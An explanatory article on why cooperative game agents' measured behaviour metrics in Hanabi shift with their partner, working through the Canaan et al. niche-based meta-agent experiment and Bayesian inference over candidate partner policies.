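# Why a player's measured behaviour changes with its partner, and how measuring can change it

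## What a behaviour metric measures when two players share a game

Researchers who study cooperative games often describe a player's style with behaviour metrics, which are numbers that summarise how a player acts over many turns, such as how often it gives hints or how many dishes it cooks in a shared kitchen. In a two-player game, a behaviour metric depends on both players, because the partner's moves help decide which situations the player meets. The same player can therefore produce different numbers with different partners. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, reported this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share a limited supply of hints. They also noted that a system that measures its partner while playing with it may alter the behaviour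 it is trying to measure.

### Policies, partners and styles

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, for every history the player may have seen. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) builds these histories from what the player itself has done and observed, so a policy cannot depend on facts hidden from the player, such as its own cards in Hanabi. Even in a toy game with two possible actions, two possible observations and five turns, a player can face 31 different sequences of observations, and Amato's counting formula gives 2^31, or about two billion, deterministic policies. A behaviour metric reduces each policy to one number, so many policies must share the same number.

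The easiest way to obtain the number is self-play, in which a player plays with a copy of itself. (*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly and counts past versions of a player among its partners.) Self-play needs no second player and no human volunteers. But a policy tends to score higher with a copy of itself than with other partners, because both copies follow the same conventions. A convention is a way of acting that lets players coordinate if both follow it. For instance, two Hanabi players might agree to discard their oldest unidentified card first.

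Ad hoc play means playing with a partner not known in advance and without a strategy agreed beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) adds that the newcomer cannot change its teammates' policies and can influence their actions only in ways those policies already allow. A player's score in ad hoc play can differ widely from its score with a copy of itself. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports 125 games of Hanabi for every pairing in a pool of software agents. HolmesBot, an agent built from hand-written rules, averaged 20.7 points out of 25 with its own copy and 6.2 with agents of other kinds.

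A designer who expects such strangers wants to know their style because the best response, the policy that scores highest with a given partner, changes from one partner to the next. If the partner is a cook who only carries onions, for example, the useful job is delivering dishes. Finding an exact best response is generally intractable in large games, so some systems prepare several approximate ones and choose among them after watching the partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a system that holds one response for each cluster of partners and assigns a stranger to the cluster whose predicted behaviour is closest to the stranger's. This match can be wrong, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) warns that summaries of a new partner's recorded play become unreliable when that play differs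 from the training data, particularly when the partner is human.

Knowing the partner's style seems to help a designer much more in some games than in others. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library published with a benchmark study, compared a plain learning method with two others, LIAM and MeLIBA, that form an explicit internal description of the partner from the history of play. MeLIBA did markedly better than the plain method in Overcooked, a cooking game whose layouts push partners into complementary roles. Neither LIAM nor MeLIBA helped much in a food-gathering task, and both scored lower than the plain method in a small version of Hanabi. The study's hypothesis is that the best response varies sharply between partners only in tasks with strong roles. The descriptions are strings of learned numbers, not behaviour metrics such as hint rates, so the result is only indirect evidence about such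 metrics.

Evidence about a future partner often comes from self-play, even when the upcoming game is ad hoc. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for AI research, recommends showing an agent ten self-play games of its teammates before it joins them. A hint rate computed from those games measures how often a teammate hints when playing with a copy of itself. Judging whether that rate will carry over to a new partner requires breaking the metric into its components.

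### The metric as a weighted average

Call the measured player P (the player whose style someone wants to estimate) and its partner Q. The observer is the player or system that makes the estimate; it may be Q itself or someone outside the game. Sort the turns that the metric counts into situations, and write s for any one of them. Then

m(P with Q) = Σ d(s) × g(s), summed over all situations s.

Here g(s) is how often P acts in the given way when in situation s, and d(s) is the share of counted turns in which the pair is in s. P's policy determines g, while d depends on both players because the moves of both affect which situation comes next.

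Suppose P gives a hint on 90% of the turns when its partner holds a useful card that nobody has hinted at, and on 20% of other turns. In self-play the two situations are equally common. Now suppose P has a bolder partner that plays its cards without waiting for hints, so it seldom holds a useful unhinted card for long.

| Situation on P's turn | P's hint rate, g(s) | Share of turns in self-play | Share of turns with Q |
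|---|---|---|---|
| Partner holds a useful unhinted card | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Any other turn | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P's overall hint rate | | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The self-play figure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. With Q, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. P would look like a much quieter player to anyone who saw only the games with Q, but P follows the same policy in both sets of games. The change in a behaviour metric when the same policy meets a different partner is called partner dependence.

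As long as g stays the same, the difference between the shares in self-play and the shares with Q limits how much the metric can change. If d(s) is the share of turns spent in situation s in self-play and d′(s) is the share with Q, the metric changes by Σ (d(s) − d′(s)) × g(s). Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the positive differences have the same total size as the negative ones. That total is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the share of turns one would have to move to other situations to turn one distribution into the other. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the metric can rise or fall by at most this distance. It changes by the full distance when g is 1 wherever the difference is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, or the reverse. In the example, the distance is 0.3 and the actual change is 0.21.

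The limit on the size of the change can be tightened from 0.3 to 0.21. Subtracting P's lowest hint rate from every g(s) does not alter the change, because the differences in the situations' probabilities add up to zero. The size of the change therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between P's highest and lowest hint rates, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With only two situations, it always equals this tighter limit.

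A self-play score alone doesn't show whether a player's hinting depends on its partner. A player that hints on 55% of its turns, whatever its partner holds, scores 0.55 in self-play, the same as P. When each is paired with Q, that player still scores 0.55, but P drops to 0.34. P's score changes because P considers whether a hint would be useful before giving one, as a good player usually does.

A player whose behaviour depends on its partner can be the more skilled one, as an experiment with simulated household robots also suggests. Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, paired the same trained robot with a series of unfamiliar partners and recorded which parts of a tidying job it completed itself. A robot trained with their own method took on different parts with different partners. A robot trained with an older method kept to the same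 parts and worked poorly with partners that tended to do those parts too. Across unfamiliar partners, the flexible robot's teams finished the job in 66.7% of trials and the other robot's teams in 56.9%. A measure of which half of the job a robot does would therefore have varied less for the robot that cooperated less well.

A metric's value also depends on which turns it counts. The hint metric of Canaan and colleagues counts only turns that begin with a hint available, so turns on which P could not hint do not lower it. Other metrics divide by every turn or keep a running count. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests describing a team in a kitchen by the number of dirty plates its first member cleans. A partner who gets to the sink first will lower that count, regardless of the first member's habits.

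Siu and colleagues report an example. One of their metrics is the share of an agent's turns on which it plays a card already known to be unplayable. RandomBot, which picks its moves at random and so can't be avoiding this blunder deliberately, had the lowest rate in their results, about 0.1%. HolmesBot was next at 0.2%, and the six other agents they report ranged from 0.8% to 1.2%. Siu and colleagues think RandomBot and HolmesBot probably lose so early that they seldom hold a card they know to be unplayable. In the formula, d is small for the situation where the blunder is possible, so the metric is low even if g is not.

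Collecting more games would not remove the partner's influence from the measurement. *AutoQD* (2025), a method for finding policies that behave differently from one another, estimates a policy's behaviour by averaging a description of it over several sampled runs, five in the main experiments. This works for a single player in a fixed environment because the policy alone determines how often each situation arises, so the average converges to a value that belongs to the policy. With two players, the partner also affects which situations arise, so the average converges to a value for the pair. A thousand more games with Q would make the estimate of 0.34 more certain but would not move it closer to 0.55.

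### Three causes of a changed reading

In the example, P's measured behaviour changes only because the partner changes how often each situation arises. P's hint rate within each situation stays the same, so the change requires no learning or memory. Mirsky and colleagues give flocking as an example of teammates that follow a fixed policy while the newcomer directly influences their actions. A player that ignores its partner is an exception to this effect. Some of the test partners used by Szot and colleagues followed a scripted plan without even trying to avoid collisions, and a count of such a player's planned actions would hardly vary from partner to partner.

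A player's metric can also change because the player adapts to its partner. Amato distinguishes reactive policies, which depend only on the latest observation, from policies that use the whole history. A player whose policy uses the history can treat the same situation differently depending on what its partner did earlier. Suppose P notices that Q ignores its hints, so P cuts its hint rate for useful cards from 90% to 40%. The metric with Q becomes 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is 0.31 lower than in self-play. This fall exceeds the limit of 0.3, which holds only if g stays the same. The new mix of situations accounts for 0.21 of the fall, and P's new habit accounts for 0.10.

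Strictly speaking, P's policy has not changed even then, since a policy specifies what to do after every history, including histories full of ignored hints. The limit would hold again if we treated each complete history as a separate situation, but it would rule out very little. Two partners that play differently soon produce almost entirely different histories, which pushes the total variation distance towards 1.

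Because players adapt to their partners, a behaviour metric also depends on when it is taken. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that uses the record of earlier games to adapt to its partner. When the experimenters replaced its partner in Overcooked with one with different preferences, the agent needed 3.67 games on average, and at most six, to reach its usual score with the new partner. They measured scores, not habits, but if the agent's habits also change during those games, a metric taken then would mix how it played with the old partner and how it plays with the new one.

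The remaining cause, observer interference, arises when the observer is also the partner. It is the change in the measured behaviour caused by the observer's own moves, including moves chosen because of its estimate so far. If the observer plays the same way throughout, interference is just partner dependence with the observer in the role of Q. But an observer usually makes its estimate in order to act on it, and it has to start playing before it has one. The system in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* needs some history before it can infer anything about its partner, so it begins each episode with a policy drawn at random from its stock, and its first evidence is the partner's reaction to that arbitrary choice.

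The observer's estimate can also reinforce itself. Suppose P has its original habits again, and the observer considers it talkative if the hint rate so far is above 0.45 and quiet otherwise. When the observer thinks P is talkative, it waits for hints, which keeps useful cards in its hand and produces the even split of situations. When it thinks P is quiet, it plays boldly and produces the 20 to 80 split. If P happens to give few hints in the opening turns, the observer turns bold, the rate settles towards 0.34, and the observer goes on believing that P is quiet. With a different run of cards at the start, it would have waited for hints, seen a rate near 0.55 and gone on believing that P is talkative. The observer's records agree with its belief in both cases, even though P's policy is the same.

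A spectator could keep the tally instead, watching P play with Q without ever making a move. If P's habits are fixed, the spectator still records 0.34, because Q still produces the split of 20 to 80. If P adapts to having its hints ignored, the spectator records 0.24. Using a spectator removes observer interference, provided that Q does not see the tally and play by it, but the shift in situations and the adaptation remain.

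## The Hanabi experiment that exposed the problem

The experiment grew out of a plan to build a Hanabi player that could cooperate with strangers. In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) generated several hundred players with different styles and recorded how well each scored with every other. They suggested that if a new player could identify its partner's style, it could use these records to choose a policy that suits the partner. The same four researchers, joined by Xianbo Gao, tried this in 2020. Their new player scored lower than one that treated every partner alike, and they found that it was misjudging its partners' styles. A 2022 revision of the paper replaced this experiment. In its successor, *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi*, the player infers the partner's policy instead.

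### A game with too few hints

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards. The pair tries to build one stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. Each hint uses one of the eight information tokens the players share, and the pair recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. A player may play a card it knows nothing about, but if the card does not fit on any stack, the pair loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

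According to *The Hanabi Challenge*, a two-player game can contain at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. This is too few to tell the players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore act on partial information, and how much a player knows depends on how its partner uses the hint tokens.

Under the published rules, a pair that loses all three lives scores zero. Canaan and colleagues (2019) instead counted the cards played before the game ended, a common convention in earlier research. This matters because some of their players were very reckless and would often have scored zero under the published rules.

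### Communicativeness and Information per Play

In the 2020 experiment, Canaan and colleagues described each player by two behaviour metrics. One is communicativeness, the hint rate mentioned earlier, which counts only turns when a token is available.

Information per Play (IPP) measures how much a player knows about the cards it plays. Each card has two attributes, colour and rank. IPP is the average number of these the player knows when it plays a card, divided by two, so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, if a player plays four cards, and knows both attributes of two of them, one attribute of another and neither attribute of the last, its IPP is (2 + 2 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 2) = 0.625.

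Researchers still use both metrics. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) calculated them from 50,000 self-play games by software agents that imitate human players, and found values nearly identical to those in a large set of human games. This is good evidence that the imitation worked in self-play, but it doesn't show what values the agents would have with an unfamiliar partner.

In 2019, Canaan and colleagues used a metric called Risk Aversion instead of IPP. It is the average probability that a card will fit when the player plays it, given the literal content of the hints the player has received and the cards it can see. A player that plays only cards it is sure of scores 1.

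An observer that takes part in the game cannot calculate Risk Aversion accurately. Suppose the measured player knows only that one of its cards is red, and the red stack needs a 2. If the observer holds both of the deck's red 2s, the measured player can see them and knows that its own card is not playable. The observer cannot see its own hand, so it would calculate a probability above zero that the card is playable. IPP avoids this problem because both players know which hints the measured player has received. Canaan and colleagues gave this as a reason for the change, since their new player would have to estimate its partner's style during play.

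### Finding several hundred players by self-play

Each player in the experiment was a list of 15 rules drawn from a stock of 135. On its turn, the player follows the first rule on its list that applies. A rule to discard a random card is therefore never used if it comes after a rule to discard the oldest card. The rules depend on the current state of the game, so these players do not form opinions of their partners or carry habits from one game to the next.

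Canaan and colleagues found the lists with a search algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into niches by their behaviour and keeps the best candidate, the elite, in each niche. They divided Communicativeness and IPP each into 20 intervals of width 0.05, which gave a grid of 400 niches. The search started with 10,000 random lists, then made new candidates from existing elites. Each rule had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, and half the time the search also mixed in rules from a second elite.

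Every candidate played 100 games with a copy of itself. Its average score and two behaviour metrics were calculated from these games, and the two metrics determined its niche. If the niche already had an elite, the elite played another 100 games, and whichever player scored higher took the niche. Retesting the elite made it harder for a player to hold a niche because of one lucky set of deals.

The researchers ran the search three times, with a million candidates each time. The runs filled 311, 311 and 310 niches with players that scored above zero, 932 players in all. In 1,000 further games of self-play, the best player of each run averaged about 20 points, and the average over all filled niches was about 10. The best player in the first run had an IPP between 0.70 and 0.75 and a Communicativeness between 0.50 and 0.55.

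The niches with high IPP and low Communicativeness stayed largely empty. A player in one of them would seldom give hints and would play only cards it knew a lot about. In self-play its partner gives hints just as seldom, so neither copy learns enough to play a card and the pair scores zero. The same player might do quite well with a partner that hints often. Self-play therefore excluded from the population a type of player that someone could easily meet in ad hoc play.

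The 2019 search had already shown how much a lack of hints can restrict play. Canaan and colleagues had 20 niches for players that hint on fewer than 5% of the turns when they could, and only two of those niches had a score above zero. Both had a Risk Aversion between 0.25 and 0.35. These values fit players that play their cards blindly. At the start of the game only 1s are playable, and 15 of the 50 cards are 1s, so an unknown card has a 0.3 chance of being playable.

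The same study paired all 326 of its scoring players with one another, for about 43 million games in total. One player that hinted on 15 to 20% of its opportunities averaged 1.42 points with its own copy but 7.80 across the whole pool. The strongest player's average fell from 20.51 with its own copy to 12.47 across the pool. The study also describes a hypothetical "timid" player that never gives a hint until its partner has given one. Two copies of this player would wait for each other throughout the game, so its Communicativeness in self-play would be exactly zero, even if it hinted constantly with a partner that hinted first.

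### The response table and its three users

To prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, Canaan and colleagues had each member of a population play several hundred games with every other member and with itself. For each niche, they listed the member that scored highest with that niche's elite, and they called the list a response table. An observer that has placed its partner in a niche can then follow the policy listed for that niche. Each listed policy is the best of about 310 candidates, so it may fall well short of an exact best response.

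Many of the listed policies belonged to players that also did well in self-play. But players in some niches were best matched with a partner whose Communicativeness was close to 1. The authors hypothesized that these players are reckless. They use information when they have it but play cards even without it, so they benefit from a partner that almost never passes up a hint. Canaan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2019, when ten players with very low Risk Aversion did best with partners that seldom gave hints. They suspected that these players used information to pick out cards that would not fit, so withholding hints kept them from doing harm.

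The approach assumed that a policy that works well with one player in a niche also works well with other players in that niche, and that the observer can find its partner's niche during play. To test these assumptions, the researchers built three versions of the observer, which they called a meta-agent because it chooses among policies.

The Oracle received its partner's correct self-play niche from outside the game and followed the policy listed for that niche in the response table. The Generalist followed the same policy with every partner, that of the player with the highest average score across its population. The Adaptive version calculated its partner's metrics from the games they had played together and followed the policy listed for the niche those metrics indicated.

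The original design combined the last two versions. The observer would follow the generalist policy until it had watched its partner for a set number of turns, then switch to the response table. (The printed pseudocode swaps these two branches, but the text is clear.) In early trials, when the observer switched made little difference to its performance afterwards, so the experiment compared an observer that switches immediately, the Adaptive version, with one that never switches.

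The researchers built each version from each of the three populations, and each of the nine resulting observers played 1,000 games with every player in all three. An identifier let an observer recognise a partner from one game to the next and keep adding to the same tallies. These are the average scores:

| Observer | What it uses to choose a policy | With the population it was built from | With all three populations |
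|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The partner's correct self-play niche | 12.99 | 12.72 |
| Generalist | Nothing about the partner | 12.25 | 12.04 |
| Adaptive | Its own estimate of the partner's niche | 10.37 | 10.35 |

The Oracle outscored the Generalist by about 0.7 points because it knew its partner's self-play niche. Most of this lead remained when observers played with unfamiliar partners, from outside their own populations. In those games, the Oracle averaged 12.59 and the Generalist 11.93.

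The first assumption holds up reasonably well, at least for players built from the same pool of rules. Players from the same niche in different runs had, on average, fewer than one rule in the same position, and they chose the same action in 62% of recorded game states. Yet they averaged 10.02 points when Canaan and colleagues paired them, compared with 10.04 in self-play.

The Adaptive observer scored almost two points less than the Generalist with the population it was built from, although its response table had an entry for each of those partners. It scored only 0.03 points more with its own population than with the other two, while the Oracle and the Generalist each scored 0.3 to 0.4 points more with theirs. This is roughly what we would expect if the Adaptive observer rarely used the entry meant for its partner.

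### How far off the estimates were

Canaan and colleagues then compared one Adaptive observer's final estimates for 311 partners with those partners' self-play values. The observer was built from the first population.

| Metric | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Communicativeness | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| IPP | 0.27 | −0.20 |

A niche is only 0.05 wide, so estimates of Communicativeness were off by about two niches on average, and estimates of IPP by more than five. Most of the error came from underestimates. From the two averages for IPP, we can calculate that underestimates contributed (0.27 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.235 to the mean absolute error, or 87% of it, and overestimates only 0.035. The same calculation for Communicativeness gives underestimates 82% of the error.

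An error of 0.27 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. If the partners' self-play values were spread evenly along the scale, always guessing 0.5 would give a mean absolute error of 0.25. The estimates could still have been useful for ranking partners, because a shortfall common to all of them would not change their order. Adding 0.20 to every estimate would have removed the average shortfall, but not any error that varied between partners.

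The observer played 1,000 games with each partner, so a lack of data cannot explain errors this large. There is also no reason to think it miscounted. Its tallies recorded what each partner did when playing with the observer. They count as errors only because the response table is organised by what each partner does when playing with a copy of itself.

The authors suspected that the partners were behaving differently than they had in self-play. To illustrate this, they described a hypothetical player that plays any card it judges likely enough to fit. How much this player knows about the cards it plays depends on how quickly its partner's hints convince it that a card is playable.

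The opening of a game shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the player plays a card once it thinks the chance of success is at least 60%. If we ignore the cards it can see in its partner's hand, an unknown card has a 30% chance of being a 1. Hearing that the card is red leaves the chance at 30%, because three of the ten red cards are 1s. Hearing that it is a 1 raises the chance to 100%.

If its partner names the rank first, the player acts after one hint, knowing one attribute of the card, so the card counts as 0.5 towards its IPP. If the partner names the colour first, the player waits until it is also told the rank, and the card counts as 1. The player follows the same policy and takes the same risk in both cases. Its Risk Aversion would be 1 with either partner, but its IPP would be twice as high with the partner that names the colour first.

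### From estimate to hints and back to the estimate

The Adaptive observer gives different hints from the partner's own copy, and it uses its current estimate to choose which policy to follow and therefore which hints to give.

Suppose a reckless player P plays a card that it knows nothing about. The observer adds a zero to its tally, and its estimate of P's IPP falls into a lower niche. On its next turn, the observer looks up that niche and finds a policy that gives a hint whenever it can. Following this policy, the observer tells P which of its cards are 2s. P uses information when it has some, so it plays one of the 2s, and the observer records a play with one known attribute. The estimate rises, and the observer may then look up a different niche and give fewer hints.

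We can follow this over a longer period with invented numbers. Suppose P's IPP is 0.30 with its own copy or any other moderate hinter, and 0.60 with a constant hinter, which hints at every opportunity. The observer starts as a moderate hinter, then acts as a constant hinter whenever its estimate is below 0.50 and as a moderate one otherwise. Each row of the table covers 20 cards played by P.

| Cards played by P | Observer's hinting | P's IPP on these cards | Estimate from all cards so far |
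|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Moderate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 21–40 | Constant | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 41–60 | Constant | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 61–80 | Moderate | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 81–100 | Constant | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 101–120 | Constant | 0.60 | 0.50 |

After the first 20 cards, the estimate equals P's self-play value. The observer responds correctly to it, but that response immediately makes the estimate wrong. From then on, the estimate stays close to 0.50, the value at which the observer changes its policy. More games will keep it even closer to that value, because each new card changes the running average less.

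Let R(x) be the policy that the observer follows when its estimate is x, and let m(P with R(x)) be P's long-run IPP when it plays with that policy. The estimate can settle at x only if m(P with R(x)) equals x or lies in the same niche. P's self-play value, m(P with P), need not satisfy this condition. In the example, R(0.30) produces an IPP of 0.60, so even an observer that started with the correct estimate of 0.30 would move away from it. The Oracle avoids this problem because it keeps the niche it was given, whatever its partner does.

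With other values of m(P with R(x)), the estimate might settle on a false value that the observer's own play keeps confirming, as happened to the observer who sorted partners into talkative and quiet. It might also fall in one of the roughly 90 empty niches. A player that rarely gives hints can have a high IPP if the observer gives many hints, but no elite in the population has that combination, so the response table has no entry for it.

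In the example, the observer overestimates P's IPP, but underestimates made up most of the error in the experiment. A loop of exactly this kind therefore can't have been the main cause, though it may have affected some partners.

### Why IPP suffered more than Communicativeness

In a two-player game, only the observer can give hints about the measured player's cards. The measured player decides which cards to play and when, but every known attribute that counts towards its IPP comes from the observer. If the observer never gave a hint, any measured player that played a card would have an IPP of zero, whether it was reckless or normally waited for information. Communicativeness could still differ between measured players, because each would still choose whether to give hints.

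In terms of the earlier weighted average, Communicativeness combines the measured player's habits, g(s), with the situations it encounters, d(s). A partner can change those situations, but it doesn't change the habits of the rule-based players in this experiment. IPP is closer to an average of the situations, because it measures what the measured player knew whenever it played a card, which depended largely on the hints it had received.

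Partners vary in how useful their hints are. *The Convention Gap* (2026) examined games between humans and three AI partners, and calculated what fraction of the cards picked out by each hint were playable at the time. The averages for the three partners were 61.9%, 63.9% and 49.6%. These figures support the premise of the authors' explanation, but they measure only the quality of the hints, not their effect on the human players' IPP.

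A player's measured communicativeness can also change with its partner. If a player's rules have it play a card that is probably playable before it considers giving a hint, each useful hint from the observer can turn one of the player's hinting turns into a playing turn, so a more helpful observer would record a less communicative partner. The observer can also use up the shared hint tokens, which removes some of the player's turns from the count, and the remaining turns may be unrepresentative.

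The smaller error for Communicativeness fits this account. But the comparison involves only two metrics and one observer's estimates, so it is fairly weak evidence about which kinds of metric carry over from one partner to another.

### A control for the authors' explanation

Canaan and colleagues presented their explanation as speculation, and they did not run a control that would separate partner dependence from observer interference. The observer did poorly even with its own population, so a failure of the response table to transfer cannot explain the results. The partners could not have learned during play, because their rules respond only to the state of the game. Any change in their behaviour must therefore have come from the situations they met. The experiment does not show whether any unfamiliar observer would have produced those situations, or whether they arose because this observer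 kept acting on its estimate.

The answer affects how to repair the system. If any fixed observer would produce the same errors, the researchers could record every player's metrics in games with the Generalist and organise the response table by those values instead of the self-play values. A new observer would follow the generalist policy until it had an estimate, look up its partner in the table once, and then stop measuring. If most of the error comes from acting on the estimate, this repair would soon fail for an observer that kept updating its estimate.

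The early trials with different switching points weakly suggest that ordinary partner dependence was enough to cause trouble. An observer that switches late forms its first estimate while following a fixed policy. If fixed play had produced accurate estimates, switching late should have led to better scores afterwards, but the authors saw little difference. However, the paper reports no scores for these trials, and a late-switching observer that kept updating could have spoiled a good estimate after the switch.

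A direct test would measure the same partner, P, in four ways. The IPP values here are invented.

| P's partner | Does its choice of policy respond to P? | P's IPP |
|---|---|---|
| P's own copy | No | 0.60 |
| Generalist | No | 0.45 |
| Observer with a borrowed sequence of policies | No | 0.42 |
| Adaptive observer | Yes | 0.36 |

The observer in the third row follows a sequence of policies that the Adaptive observer used with another partner. It switches as often as the Adaptive observer normally does, but P's behaviour doesn't affect when it switches or what it switches to. Averaging over several sequences would reduce the effect of an unusual one.

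In this example, P's IPP is 0.24 lower with the Adaptive observer than in self-play. Playing with a fixed but unfamiliar partner accounts for 0.15 of the fall, and playing with a changing mixture of policies accounts for another 0.03. The remaining 0.06 arises because the observer chooses its policies in response to P. If this last difference were close to zero for most partners, the feedback loop would be possible but would matter little in practice. Each partner needs a separate comparison before averaging, because the loop may raise IPP for some partners and lower it for others.

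The Generalist had already played 1,000 games with each of the same partners, so counting known attributes in those games would have filled the second row. One borrowed sequence for each of the 311 partners would require 311,000 new games, far fewer than the 43 million in the 2019 study.

Other researchers have collected similar statistics for fixed pairings, as Siu and colleagues did for their pool of agents. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) studies patterns of communication between rule-based players and players trained by reinforcement learning. *hanabi ad hoc learning*, a code repository for such experiments, tracks Communicativeness, IPP and the number of correct and incorrect plays. Experiments like these could fill the first two rows of the table for many players, but the last two rows need an observer that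 keeps an estimate and acts on it.

The test would explain the errors in the estimates, but not by itself the whole loss of nearly two points. Changing policy mid-game may also lower the score, for instance if one policy keeps a card that the next one discards. This effect could be measured by having an observer that otherwise follows the Oracle's policy make the same switches as the Adaptive observer.

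Canaan and colleagues proposed looking for behaviour metrics that change less between self-play and ad hoc play. They also proposed that an observer "triangulate" its partner's behaviour by trying several strategies and recording the response to each.

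## Inferring the partner's whole policy instead of its averages

In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi*, the successor to the niche experiment, the observer, called the Bayesian Meta-Agent, starts with a list of complete policies its partner might be following and calculates how well each one accounts for the partner's moves. MAP-Elites still supplies the list, so the policies differ in style, but the observer no longer has to find its partner's niche during play.

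The idea had already been tried in Hanabi. In their 2020 paper, Canaan and colleagues describe Goodman's program, which won a 2018 competition. It modelled a pool of sample players and tracked which one best approximated its current partner. When paired with unfamiliar partners in the competition, it averaged 13.28 points, while the runner-up, a rule-based player from Canaan's group, averaged 12.85. The margin is weak evidence for the value of tracking the partner, because Goodman's program also searched ahead through possible continuations of the game.

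### A belief over candidate policies

The observer's belief is a probability for each candidate, and at the start all candidates are equally probable. After each of the partner's moves, Bayes' rule multiplies a candidate's probability by the probability that this candidate would have made that move. The observer then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Over a whole record of play,

p(π | record) ∝ p(π) × Π π(aₜ | hₜ), multiplied over all the partner's turns t.

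Here p(π) is the starting probability of candidate π, aₜ is the partner's move on turn t, and hₜ is the history the partner had seen by then.

The Adaptive version of the Bayesian Meta-Agent chooses its response using the updated belief, while the Generalist version uses the uniform starting belief throughout. A natural rule is to pick the response with the highest expected score. Under a uniform belief, that response is the policy with the best average across all candidates, as it was for the Generalist of 2020.

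The observer can also use expected scores to decide when to play cautiously. Suppose a specialised response scores 18 with candidate 1 and 4 with candidate 2, and a cautious response scores 13 with either. If the observer gives candidate 1 a probability of 0.6, the specialised response has an expected score of 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 4 = 12.4, which is below the cautious response's 13. The specialised response is better only when the probability exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64. The Adaptive observer of 2020 had no such safeguard, since it followed the entry for its partner's apparent niche however little it had seen.

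The Adaptive version outscored the Generalist in episodes of ten games with the same partner, whereas the failed niche observer had lost to its Generalist even with 1,000 games per partner. Ten games still contain a fair amount of evidence. The 2020 paper recorded 149,611 game states in 3,110 games, or about 48 per game, so a partner makes roughly 24 moves per game, or 240 in ten games.

Canaan and colleagues claim this advantage only for partners from the population that supplied the candidates. The observer's list of candidates therefore includes the partner's true policy, which is the easiest case for Bayes' rule. The result shows that a belief over policies can work where the niche estimate failed, but a partner from outside that population would be a harder test.

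### Why the observer's own moves do not bias the belief

The probability of a complete record of play is the product of three parts: the probabilities of the partner's moves, the observer's moves and the cards drawn from the deck. Only the first part depends on which candidate the partner is following. The observer chooses its moves based on what it has seen and any belief it has formed from that, which are the same whichever candidate is true. Its moves therefore contribute the same factor to every candidate's total, and this factor cancels when the observer rescales the probabilities.

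The observer's moves still affect which histories the partner meets. But each candidate is a rule for every history, so the observer can compare the partner's move with what each candidate would do in the history that arose. In terms of the weighted average, the method compares the partner's habits, g(s), situation by situation, so the shares, d(s), don't have to match those in self-play.

Two players in the earlier example both hint on 55% of their turns in self-play but follow different policies. Candidate 1, which is P, hints at a rate of 0.90 when its partner holds a useful unhinted card and 0.20 otherwise, while candidate 2 hints at a rate of 0.55 in both situations. A response table organised by hint rate could not separate them even if the observer measured that rate perfectly.

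Now suppose the observer plays boldly, and the partner has ten turns with a hint token available.

| Situation on the partner's turn | Hints given | Probability under candidate 1 | Probability under candidate 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer holds a useful unhinted card | 2 of 2 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.55² = 0.3025 | 2.7 |
| Any other turn | 2 of 8 | 0.2² × 0.8⁶ = 0.0105 | 0.55² × 0.45⁶ = 0.0025 | 4.2 |
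| All ten turns | 4 of 10 | 0.0085 | 0.00076 | 11.2 |

If the candidates started out equally probable, candidate 1 now has a probability of about 0.92. The overall hint rate in these turns is 0.40, well below 0.55, because many of them were turns on which candidate 1 would seldom hint. The calculation allows for that, so the low rate does not mislead the observer.

The observer's style does affect how fast it learns. If the partner follows candidate 1, the geometric mean of the ratio over many sets of ten turns is about 16 to 1 when situations are split evenly, and about 14 to 1 with the 20 to 80 split that bold play produces. Unlike the observer that sorted partners into talkative and quiet, an observer comparing these two candidates would end up favouring candidate 1 whatever the opening cards.

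The observer learns nothing from a move that all candidates would make with the same probability, because the move leaves their relative odds unchanged. Players from the same niche in different runs of the 2020 search chose the same action in 62% of recorded states, so only the other 38% could help tell such a pair apart. If the observer's play never leads to a situation where two candidates differ, its belief will stay divided between them however many games they play. The observer could choose moves that lead to such situations, though these moves may lose points.

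### What the partner may have seen

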